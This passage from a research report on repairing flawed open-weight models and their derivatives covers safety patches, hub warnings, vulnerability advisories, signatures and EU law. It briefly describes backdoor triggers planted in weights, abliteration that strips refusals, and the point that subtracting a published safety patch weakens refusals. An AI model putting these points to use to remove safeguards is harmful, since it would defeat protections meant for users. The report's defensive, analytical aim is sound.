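The patch mostly didn't restore what the models had lost, although their average scores recovered 55% of the loss in the Llama group and 36% in the Qwen group. The Llama models lost the most in knowledge and reasoning, where the patch made no difference. Their average rose because their safety scores ended up above the original model's. The Qwen models' main problem was that they refused too many harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse.

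The average loss of 4.2 points is also somewhat inflated, because one of the eight models is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, the parent of the safe version, which never had that version's safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 2.6 points.

Three of the eight Llama models scored lower overall after the patch. Two of these, Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP_Agent, had scored better than the safe original before it. This looks like derivative C in the two-weight example, where a correction harms a model that didn't need it.

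The choice of harmless prompts greatly changes the patch's effect. Han and Takahashi's set included many that look dangerous but aren't, and subtracting their average may have made patched models more likely to treat such prompts as suspicious. When they used ordinary instructions instead, the patch's effect on Vikhr-Instruct went from −1.8 points to +0.5. A Qwen model trained on harmful data improved by 2.8 points instead of 0.2, although its gain in safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

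The patch did less for larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B had lost 6.0 points on average and regained 0.6 with it. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B had lost 3.6 points, and the patch lowered their score by another 0.4. Their safety score rose by 5.6 points, but their willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 7.6.

They also compared three methods on the eight small Llama models. RESTA raised the overall score by the same 2.3 points, improving safety less (5.9 points) but slightly improving results on harmless requests (1.6). SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs, lowered the overall score by 2.4 points because the models refused far more harmless requests. RESTA seems the better choice for a derivative that already refuses too much.

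Differences of two or three points are weak evidence here. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. With a single judge, the gain in safety could turn into a loss. Some verdicts changed from "answered" to "refused" even though the two answers began almost identically.

### When the base model has no refusals to restore

RESTA, TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter all use a safe version of the base model as the source of the behaviour that the fine-tuned model lacks. They can't remove a falsehood or hidden trigger that is already in the base model. They also can't get refusal behaviour from Mistral AI's original 7B model, because it has no moderation mechanisms.

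*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct a flawed model by inserting a trained prefix of 50 artificial tokens before every prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The prefix is first trained to make the model reproduce a safer model's answers, then to make it favor those answers over its own. The method needs only answers from the safer model, which can come from a different family. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters.

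Adding a trained prefix reduced toxic text, gender bias and harmful answers in models from several families, including a Mistral 7B model. A plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" reduced toxicity and bias much less. Users can add the prefix without the model owner's help, but they have to run the model in a program that accepts one. The researchers train a separate prefix for each model, so it is unclear whether a prefix made for a base model would also work on its derivatives.

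### Quantised copies and merges

A quantised copy doesn't need its own repair if someone has repaired the model it came from, because anyone can quantise the repaired model. Most of the repair should survive at 4 or 8 bits, but the new copy is still worth testing.

A small correction can be lost if it is applied after quantisation. Suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, and the correction adds 0.03 to a weight of 0.34. Correcting first gives 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. If only the quantised copy is left, the weight is already 0.3, and adding 0.03 gives 0.33, which rounds back to 0.3. Rounding to the same grid erases every correction smaller than half a step (0.05 here). A user who has only the quantised copy can avoid this by loading the correction as a separate adapter, which many programs allow, so that it keeps its full precision.

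The size of the correction for a merge depends on where the flaw came from. If both parents descend from the flawed base, the user adds the whole correction, because averaging keeps a shared base in full. If only parent A needs a correction c_A, the user multiplies it by A's weight in the average and adds (1 − t)c_A. This method would be only approximate for a merge like Weyaxi's, which isn't a plain average.

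Repeating the merge with corrected parents is usually safer. Merging involves no training and takes little computing power, but every parent and the recipe must be available. For the merge with 65 parents, obtaining them could be harder than the repair itself. The main results for RESTA, TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter do not cover quantised copies or merges, so these methods' side effects on such models are unknown.

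### Choosing a method

| Method | What it requires | Work | Largest model tested | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fine-tuning | Corrected base, training data, settings | Hours or more of training per derivative | Standard practice at any size | Usually only the owner |
| Add the base's correction | Old and new base with the same shape | Arithmetic | 8 billion parameters | Anyone with the weights |
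| Reuse the old adapter | New base with the same shape | None | 8 billion | Anyone |
| Train on the old model's answers (Heirloom) | Old model, new base, typical inputs | Under an hour on a phone for a small model | 4 billion | Anyone who can train an adapter |
| RESTA | Safe base, about 100 harmful examples | One short training run per base | 9 billion | A developer or security team makes the patch, anyone can add it |
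| TRACE | Safe base, harmful and ordinary examples | One longer training run per base | 9 billion | As for RESTA |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Safe base, harmful and harmless prompts | Minutes per base, no training | 27 billion | As for RESTA |
| Trained prefix | Answers from a safer model | One training run per model | 13 billion | Anyone whose software accepts a prefix |

When a developer has released a corrected base model of the same shape, the obvious first attempt is to add the correction to the derivative's weights. This needs no data and takes minutes, and the user can discard the result if it fails. Testing takes more effort than the repair. The user has to check whether the flaw is gone, whether the model can still perform its task, and whether it now refuses harmless requests. Each derivative needs its own tests, since the same patch helped some of Han and Takahashi's models and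 harmed others.

If the fine-tuning itself weakened the refusals, a safety patch is more suitable. The developer of a popular base model could make one and publish it with the weights, so that thousands of users wouldn't have to make their own.

Some owners won't want their models patched. People who publish "abliterated" models removed the refusals on purpose, and many of their users chose the models for that reason. A company that hosts such a model could still apply a patch, but a Safety Direction Adapter might do little. Abliteration typically deletes v(vᵀW), the part of the weights that lies along a refusal direction v. If the patch used the same direction, adding 0.2v(vᵀW) would restore only a fifth of what the owner had removed.

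Publishing a patch also lets people weaken a model's refusals by subtracting it, so Han and Takahashi plan to review the risk of misuse before they release their adapters.

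## Warnings, withdrawals and how many derivatives a fix reaches

A patch for Mistral AI's model would help only if the people running its derivatives heard about it. If a researcher found a hidden trigger in the model's weights, the news would have to pass from the researcher to Mistral AI, from Mistral AI to teknium and thousands of other owners of derivatives, and from each owner to the people who downloaded their files. Model hubs have tools for the first step but very little for the other two.

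### What a hub can show and block

The researcher could post in the Community tab of Mistral AI's repository, where Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* tells owners to answer questions and resolve issues promptly. A public post would also reveal the trigger to attackers, so the researcher might write to the company privately first. Each discussion belongs to one repository, so teknium would have to be watching Mistral AI's page to see it.

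The hub also issues some warnings itself. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit, warns users if any file is unsafe, and advises the owner to remove that file. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model file is not always malicious. The hub displays the results, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. These scanners mainly look for dangerous code and suspicious network structures, so they would probably miss a trigger that training had spread across ordinary weights.

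An owner can gate a model so that people must meet stated conditions before they download it. On Hugging Face, gating also gives the owner the username and email address of everyone who requests access, so Mistral AI could write to them about the trigger. But a gate covers only one repository, so people who download teknium's model don't pass through Mistral AI's gate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that derivatives re-uploaded to a hub don't reliably keep the original model's use restrictions either.

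Finally, Mistral AI or Hugging Face could remove the repository. That would stop new downloads from that address, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall copies people have already saved or published elsewhere. The developer of an open model also cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

### Pointing to a newer version

If Mistral AI published corrected weights in a new repository, it could enter that repository's name in the new_version field of the old model card. Hugging Face would then show a banner on the old model's page with a link to the new model. If the new model's card also had a new_version entry, the banner would link to the latest version in the series instead.

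Few owners use the field. Chen and colleagues found it in 1,899 of the hub's 1.82 million repositories, or 0.1%. They also describe this as 0.1% of updated models, but 1,899 is 1.3% of the 145,445 models that owners updated during the study. Most models probably have no successor to point to, so the share would be far below 100% even if the field were filled in for every model that has one. The count is slightly doubtful because Chen and colleagues call the field newer_version. This is probably a slip in the writing, but if they searched for that name, they would have missed the correct entries.

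Other people can propose adding the banner, but the owner has to accept the change. In *Point to newer version*, a Hugging Face employee, victor, offered one owner a ready-made change that would add it. As of December 2024, the change was still pending.

The banner also has no space for a reason, so a reader can't tell whether the new version fixes a dangerous flaw or just scores better on benchmarks. It appears only on the old model's web page, so teknium's page won't show it, and neither will a program that loads the old model by name.

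Hugging Face could use its existing base_model links to show a warning on the page of every recorded descendant. The warning would have to say that the model might have the flaw, because many descendants won't. Derivatives that name no parent would get no warning, but this approach wouldn't depend on thousands of owners reading Mistral AI's page.

### A flagged model with many users

The sentiment classifier from lxyuan, which Protect AI flagged for its pickle file, shows that a label has little effect beyond the model's own page. Nguyen and colleagues found that the classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Its 24 fine-tunes had another 11,925 downloads. The classifier's count includes all downloads since its release, so some probably came before the flag.

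One of the 449 repositories belongs to activepieces, an open-source automation tool. Its developers use the classifier in their Hugging Face plugin and publish container images built from the same code. Someone who installs the container has no reason to visit lxyuan's page and see the warning. A check inside the program could catch the problem, but Nguyen and colleagues found none in any of the recurring ways developers loaded flagged models.

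### Vulnerability identifiers for models

Warnings about a software package can reach developers who never look at its web page. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each flaw a unique identifier. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* describes a machine-readable format that lists the exact package versions or commits affected. GitHub's Dependabot compares published advisories with a project's dependency list, alerts the developer, and can propose the update.

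Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that more than 530 organisations could assign CVE identifiers, and that GitHub alone had published over 7,000 that year. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted CVE entries about AI from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI.

A bug in a program that loads models can get a CVE identifier, but people disagree about whether flaws in the models themselves should get one. In October 2025, a working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft guide on when to assign identifiers to AI flaws. The group thought most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models.

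NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the same case at more length. It proposes two tests for a flaw in a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. Jailbreaks and leaks of training data affect models in general, so the application should control who can query the model and what it returns. If a pickle file runs code, the fault is in the file format or the loader. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for deliberately backdoored weights, because the poisoned file is a specific object that people can track.

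The hypothetical trigger in Mistral AI's model might therefore qualify if an attacker had planted it. NVIDIA's argument is convincing for weaknesses that nearly every model has, because nobody could learn what to install from thousands of entries about jailbreaks. It is less convincing for a specific error that has a specific correction. When Microsoft dropped one of Phi-4's stop tokens, an advisory could have listed the faulty commits and, later, the corrected one. That error may not count as a security flaw under CVE's rules, but a notice in the same format would have helped the owners who had copied the settings.

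Advisories can cover base models more easily than derivatives. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists the ecosystems with advisories in the OSV format, including npm, PyPI and Maven, but not Hugging Face. The format could describe a flawed model, because it accepts commit identifiers and every repository on the hub has them. However, the repository for teknium's derivative shares no commits with Mistral AI's. An advisory about the base model would match none of its derivatives unless its author listed each one or the scanner followed the base_model links.

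Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect an upstream flaw with the products that contain it. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI tools were also finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. Orphaned models would raise the same question much more often.

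Chen and colleagues recommend a separate database of model flaws, with severity ratings and information about related models. It could cover safety problems that CVE excludes, but it would need staff to check the reports. Participants in the CVE forum were already struggling with duplicates and false reports from AI tools.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components, so a company that hears about a flaw can check whether it uses the affected part. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how well this would work for models. For each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, they used a tool to build a bill of materials from the model's public metadata. They left gaps unfilled to measure what owners had provided.

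The tool scores each bill out of 100. If fᵢ is the share of fields filled in category i, wᵢ the category's maximum points, and P a penalty for missing important fields, the score is

P × Σ wᵢfᵢ.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic details of the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
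| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These add up to 57.0, but the average score was 54.3. The difference is close to the 5% that the tool deducts when five or more important fields are missing, so most models probably received that penalty.

Even a score of 54 overstates the quality of the documentation. Every model gets 20 points for required fields such as the bill's own serial number, which the tool fills in automatically. The information needed to trace a flaw is often missing. Only 38,542 of the models (39%) named a dataset, so a company could not use the other bills to find models trained on faulty data.

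Every bill of materials included a package URL, a standard identifier for a component, and an advisory could use the same identifier to name a flawed model. But a tool that reads the hub's metadata can't report a parent model that the owner left out. A company using an undocumented derivative of Mistral AI's model could have a valid bill of materials and still not learn that an advisory about the base model applied to the derivative.

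### Signatures

A digital signature lets users check that files came from a particular developer and that nobody has changed them. The developer computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints. A user's program recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list. If a stranger took over a deleted account and uploaded different files under the old name, the original developer's signature would not match the new files.

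Some large companies already sign their models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. Users still have to check the signature manually when they download a model, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check it automatically before a model starts on a company's servers.

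A signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If Mistral AI had signed the weights containing the hidden trigger, the signature would be valid, and it would still match those files after the company released a correction. It wouldn't match any fine-tuned or quantised copy, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.

Teknium's signature can't confirm that TheBloke's quantised copies came from teknium's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that the person making the copy publish a record of the conversion, including the software and settings used. Someone else could then repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical, bit for bit. This would work for quantisation because it involves no training. The record would have to include any change to the prompt template, since an attacker can hide a backdoor there without changing the weights.

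Signatures could also record which model a derivative was made from. In November 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) published a framework that begins with signing models and adds linked signatures at a later stage. For example, teknium could sign a statement containing the fingerprint of the exact Mistral AI base model files used for training. If those files turned out to have a flaw, a program could search for every signed statement with that fingerprint, even if someone had since renamed or deleted the base model. The search would miss derivatives made before their owners adopted such a system.

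### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway published on Hugging Face in 2022. Its developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included more than 3,000 links suspected of leading to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safety measures.

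The group behind the list took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. At the end of that month, Runway's repository disappeared from Hugging Face. The removal came more than eight months after Thiel's report, so the timing alone doesn't show that the abuse images were the reason.

The model remained available. Another Hugging Face account, stable-diffusion-v1-5, hosts a copy of the weights, with a notice that it mirrors the withdrawn original and has no connection to Runway. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it, and full fine-tunes and merges still worked. Programs that requested Runway's repository by name could fail, but developers could fix that by switching to the copy.

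The withdrawal therefore mostly inconvenienced people whose programs depended on Runway's address. Owners of derivatives still had no corrected Stable Diffusion 1.5 to adopt. A developer would have had to retrain the model from the cleaned list to make one.

No one seems to have counted how many derivatives disappeared after Runway's repository did. A count would show whether withdrawing a model leads other owners to remove their derivatives, which may be the most a withdrawal can achieve when no correction exists.

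### When the provider runs the model

Many developers use models that a company runs on its own servers and never releases. The company can correct such a model or shut it down for every user at once. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happened to open-source applications after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models between 2024 and 2026. Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model and matched 3,933 of them to models that had already been shut down.

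After adjusting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median change came 39 days after that date. Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. Among the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% looked like planned changes with no sign of a failure.

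Some failures were hard to notice. One application identified dog breeds from photographs. After the provider retired the model it used, the application answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because the developer had made that the default answer when the model didn't respond.

Longer notice may help, as these five retirements suggest:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
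|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's fitted model, the odds of a late change are proportional to N^−1.36, where N is the number of days' notice. Doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. If 86% of developers were late with 60 days' notice, the model would predict that about 71% would be late with 120 days.

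I would treat the size of that effect cautiously because the analysis covers thousands of changes but only about a dozen retirements, and notice length varies only between retirements. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53 (p = 0.06). The Assistants API also differs from the rest because leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

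The study can't show what share of all applications moved to a new model, because it sampled only applications that had. In 94% of cases, developers had to edit the program's source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. A banner on a model's page would not affect programs like these. For the 62 applications that used a fine-tuned model, the median change added 693 lines, compared with 6 for applications that only sent prompts. The developers of those 62 applications could not reuse their old fine-tuning on the new base model, and owners of fine-tunes on a hub face the same problem.

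Shutting down a hosted model forces everyone to stop using it by a known date, but it also breaks the applications of people whom the flaw would never have harmed. If Mistral AI withdrew its model tomorrow, an owner who ignored the news would still have a working derivative.

### An illustration of reach

The reach of a fix is the share of affected derivatives that receive it within a stated time. Suppose a base model has 1,000 direct derivatives with the same flaw, and its developer publishes corrected weights in a new repository. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 68.5% of derivatives correctly named their parent, so the developer could find about 685 owners' repositories through the hub's records. Over 17 weeks, owners updated 7.0% of recorded derivatives. If each of those updates included the correction, the number of corrected derivatives would be

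1,000 × 0.685 × 0.07 ≈ 48.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that

- the 68.5%, which comes from popular text-generation models, holds for this tree
- the developer contacts every owner it can identify, and nobody else hears about the flaw
- a warning makes owners no more likely to act than usual
- every owner who updates a model applies the correction, and does so successfully.

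The last assumption is very generous, since most ordinary updates have nothing to do with a flaw in the base. The third is probably too pessimistic for a serious flaw. Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of which ones matter:

| Change to the illustration | Derivatives corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| A weight test also identifies the 315 derivatives that name no parent | 70 |
| Owners act as often as they merged ready-made safetensors files (13.9%) | 95 |
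| Owners act as often as active npm projects installed security patches by hand (44%) | 301 |
| The developer replaces the weights in the old repository, and 41% of derivatives are adapters that load the current version | 438 |

The npm figure is too high for a model hub, because it excludes inactive projects, covers much more than 17 weeks, and concerns a change that usually takes one line. The last row counts 410 adapters as loading the corrected base automatically, plus 28 other derivatives whose owners act. It is an upper limit, because some adapters specify a fixed revision and some may work badly on the new base. Even so, replacing the weights under the same name could correct more derivatives than contacting every owner, provided the developer warns people that the model has changed.

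Grandchildren would do much worse. Suppose each is a full model, so its owner has to wait for the model in between. Owners updated about 21% of derivatives that had derivatives of their own, and 6.3% of those that had none. If both model cards must also name the right parent, the share of grandchildren corrected would be

(0.685 × 0.21) × (0.685 × 0.063) ≈ 0.006,

or about 6 in 1,000, even if every update came in the right order. An owner who added the base's correction directly to a grandchild would avoid the wait.

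Users also have to get the corrected files. A program that loads the current version by name may download the new files automatically, but someone who saved a GGUF file has to download it again. If the 48 corrected models had 4.8% of the tree's users, and half of them downloaded the new files, the correction would reach 2.4% of users. The true share could be higher because owners update popular models more often.

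### How to measure reach directly

There seems to be no published measurement of how a safety correction spreads from a model to its derivatives. The nearest evidence concerns file conversions, settings, and copied source code. A survival analysis like the one Miller and colleagues applied to npm could measure this spread.

The researchers would first need a flaw with a dated correction and a reliable test. A missing stop token is the easiest case, because a program can check for it in the settings file. For a flaw in the weights, they would have to run the same prompts on every version of every model, which takes far more computation. A pilot study could start with flaws in the settings and test the weights later.

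Next, researchers would draw a random sample of descendants that had the flaw on the day the correction came out. The sample should include rarely downloaded models, every type of derivative, and models whose owners had named no parent, which would be found by testing their weights. Each week, a program would check for new files and repeat the test for the flaw. The researchers would record when the first version without the flaw appeared. A commit titled "fix" wouldn't count unless the test confirmed that the flaw was gone.

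If Tᵢ is the time until derivative i passes the test, and the sample has n derivatives, the reach by time t is

R(t) = (number of derivatives with Tᵢ ≤ t) / n.

Miller and colleagues stopped counting an npm project once it went inactive. Here, inactive derivatives must stay in the sample, because an owner's inactivity is what prevents a fix from arriving. Deleted models also need separate treatment. Suppose that over a year, owners correct 50 of 1,000 derivatives and delete 130. The reach is 5.0%. Dropping the deleted models from the count could make it appear as high as 50/870, or 5.7%, even though owners had corrected no more models.

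For grandchildren, models fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model, the researchers should record two delays, one from the base's correction to the parent's and one from the parent's to the grandchild's. This would show whether the grandchildren's owners are slow to act or don't yet have a corrected parent to work from.

With 625 derivatives, the study could estimate a reach of 7% to within about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. It would need more derivatives if a few owners had many of the models, since one owner could correct hundreds at once with a script.

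The same study could test which warnings work. Researchers could randomly assign owners to receive no personal message, a message about the flaw, or a pull request with the corrected files. They should randomize by owner, not by model, so that nobody receives two treatments. About 300 owners per group, with one model each, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%. If the flaw is dangerous, leaving a group uninformed would be wrong, so researchers could compare two kinds of message instead.

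Measuring how many users receive the fix would require Hugging Face's help. The company could use its internal logs to count the accounts that downloaded the flawed files and later the corrected ones. This count would leave out people who got the model from a mirror or a friend, or who stopped using it.

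## Legal duties and licence terms for correcting open models

No EU law or common licence clearly requires volunteers to correct a model they have given away. Two EU laws do impose duties on companies. The AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers businesses that sell software or connected devices. If a researcher found a hidden trigger in Mistral AI's original model, the two laws would probably apply as follows:

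| Who | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, which released the base model | At most, a copyright policy and a training-data summary by August 2027 | Unclear, because weights may not count as software |
| A volunteer who gives away a fine-tune | Almost certainly nothing | Nothing |
| Hugging Face, which hosts both models | Nothing as a host | Probably nothing for models it only hosts |
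| A company that sells a product containing the fine-tune | Extra duties from December 2027 if the use is high-risk | Must handle vulnerabilities in the product from December 2027 |

### What the AI Act requires of open models

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is whoever develops the model and supplies it under their own name in the course of a commercial activity, even if they don't charge for it. If a developer uploads a model to a site that someone else runs, the developer, rather than the site, is the provider.

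A provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that requires special permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify for the exemption. None of these duties requires a provider to correct a flawed model.

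The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", whether or not they are open, and presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks for as long as the model is available, which could include correcting a dangerous flaw. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Mistral AI's model is almost certainly far below that threshold.

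The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can require providers to reduce a risk or recall a model, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain those models if retraining is impossible or information about the training data is missing.

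Early enforcement seems to concern the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. A recall would work much better on a hosted model than on an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could return its users to the previous version, but it had no such option for its open model gpt-oss-120b.

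Companies that use a derivative in a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, have separate duties. Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) reports that a new regulation postponed these duties until December 2027.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Commission regards someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original:

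C_modification > C_original / 3.

If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate C_original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. A volunteer then fine-tunes all its weights on a million conversations of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens.

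| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 1.3 trillion | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Volunteer's fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning would have to be about 890 times larger to reach the threshold. If the volunteer didn't know how much computation the original training had used, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 530 times what the fine-tuning used. Model size doesn't affect the first comparison, because a larger model increases the computation for the original training and the fine-tuning by the same factor.

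Quantisation and merging involve no training, so they normally fall far below this threshold. The Llama 2 descendant with 750 billion extra training tokens is a rare example of further training on that scale. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, their duties cover only the modification; for example, they must describe the new training data.

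The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety changes. Someone can remove a model's refusals through abliteration with very little computation, while a company might use a thousand times more to teach it Finnish. The Commission chose the measure partly because providers can estimate it easily, and says it may change its approach. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

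The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change that risk. This suggests that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications, such as removing the model's refusals, but not that it must repair the modified copies.

### Vulnerability handling under the Cyber Resilience Act

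The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to imposing a duty to correct flaws. A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which should match the product's expected lifetime. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the minimum period at five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer must also supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

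These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. If attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and that the reporting duty covers products already on the market. Breaking the Act's main requirements can cost €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

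None of this applies to a volunteer who gives software away. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) doesn't treat supplying free and open-source software as a commercial activity if the supplier makes no money from it. A donation link doesn't normally change this. However, the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that donations can count as a price if people have to donate to get updates. If the Act covers models, someone who released corrected quantised copies only to paying supporters might become a manufacturer.

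Organisations that support open-source software without selling it can fall into a middle category, the open-source software steward. The *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* on cyberresilienceact.eu defines a steward as an organisation that provides sustained support for specific products intended for commercial use and helps keep them viable. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with authorities, but don't face administrative fines.

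The Act lists hosting as one form of support. Hugging Face might therefore be a steward for open-source libraries it develops, but it is hard to argue that storing nearly three million repositories is enough to keep each of them viable.

Companies that build a model into a product have much clearer duties. CMS's *AI in every product* explains that a company selling such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, even if it got the model for free. If a company sells a customer-service program containing teknium's model and someone finds an exploitable flaw in the model, the company has to deal with the risk to its program, whether or not teknium replies. It could repair its own copy, switch to another model or restrict what the program can do.

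CMS also considers fine-tuning a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which makes whoever did it the manufacturer of a new product. The same fine-tuning that is 890 times too small to trigger duties under the AI Act could therefore bring a full set of duties under the Cyber Resilience Act if a company sells the result. Someone who makes the same changes but gives the model away has duties under neither act.

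### Whether published weights are software

The Act defines software as something that "consists of computer code", and the draft guidance describes code as instructions that a computer can execute directly or after translation. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a list describing them. Read literally, the definition excludes weights published on their own but includes the loading program and any Python code in the repository. A pickle file is harder to classify because it contains instructions as well as weights. The Act's introduction also mentions "software and data", which suggests that its drafters saw them as different.

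But weights determine what a model does, much as instructions determine what an ordinary program does. An attacker who plants a trigger in them could make an AI agent leak passwords without changing any code. It would be odd if the Act covered this attack when written in Python but not when trained into the weights.

The Commission's July 2026 guidance doesn't settle how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact, and Orrick notes that further guidance may follow. The question matters most for people and companies that publish only weights. A company that sells weights as part of a program must consider the security of the whole product.

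If weights do count as software, the open-source rules require developers to share the source code, but it's also unclear what "source code" means for a model. It could mean the weights themselves, since people can modify them directly, or the training code and data, which many developers keep private.

The Act also concerns cybersecurity, so it wouldn't cover every flaw in a model. A hidden trigger that leaks data would probably qualify as a vulnerability, but a tendency to invent facts about history would not.

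### Licence terms on updates and names

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". Read as a duty to adopt corrections, this clause has several weaknesses.

The clause requires users to make reasonable efforts to adopt the latest version of a model, but it doesn't oblige the developer to correct anything. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, its users had no corrected version to adopt. The latest version may also be worse than the one it replaces. If Phi-4 had come with such a clause, users would have had to make reasonable efforts to adopt a settings file that lacked a stop token.

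The clause also may not require anyone to rebuild a derivative, because the licence defines the model and its derivatives separately and the clause mentions only the model. Reloading an adapter on a corrected base is probably a reasonable effort, but repeating a fine-tune after losing the training data probably is not.

A stricter update clause could put the developer's open-source exemption under the AI Act at risk, because the Commission allows open licences to restrict use only in limited ways. It accepts proportionate safety terms, so a licence might be allowed to require users to stop using a dangerous version. If the licence required them to install every new version, the developer might lose the exemption.

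Other licences have rules about names. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires anyone who publishes a model built with Llama 3 to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name, and later versions require just "Llama". Someone looking for derivatives with an empty base_model field could search for "Llama", although that wouldn't show which Llama model was the parent. Stalnaker and colleagues found that not everyone follows such rules.

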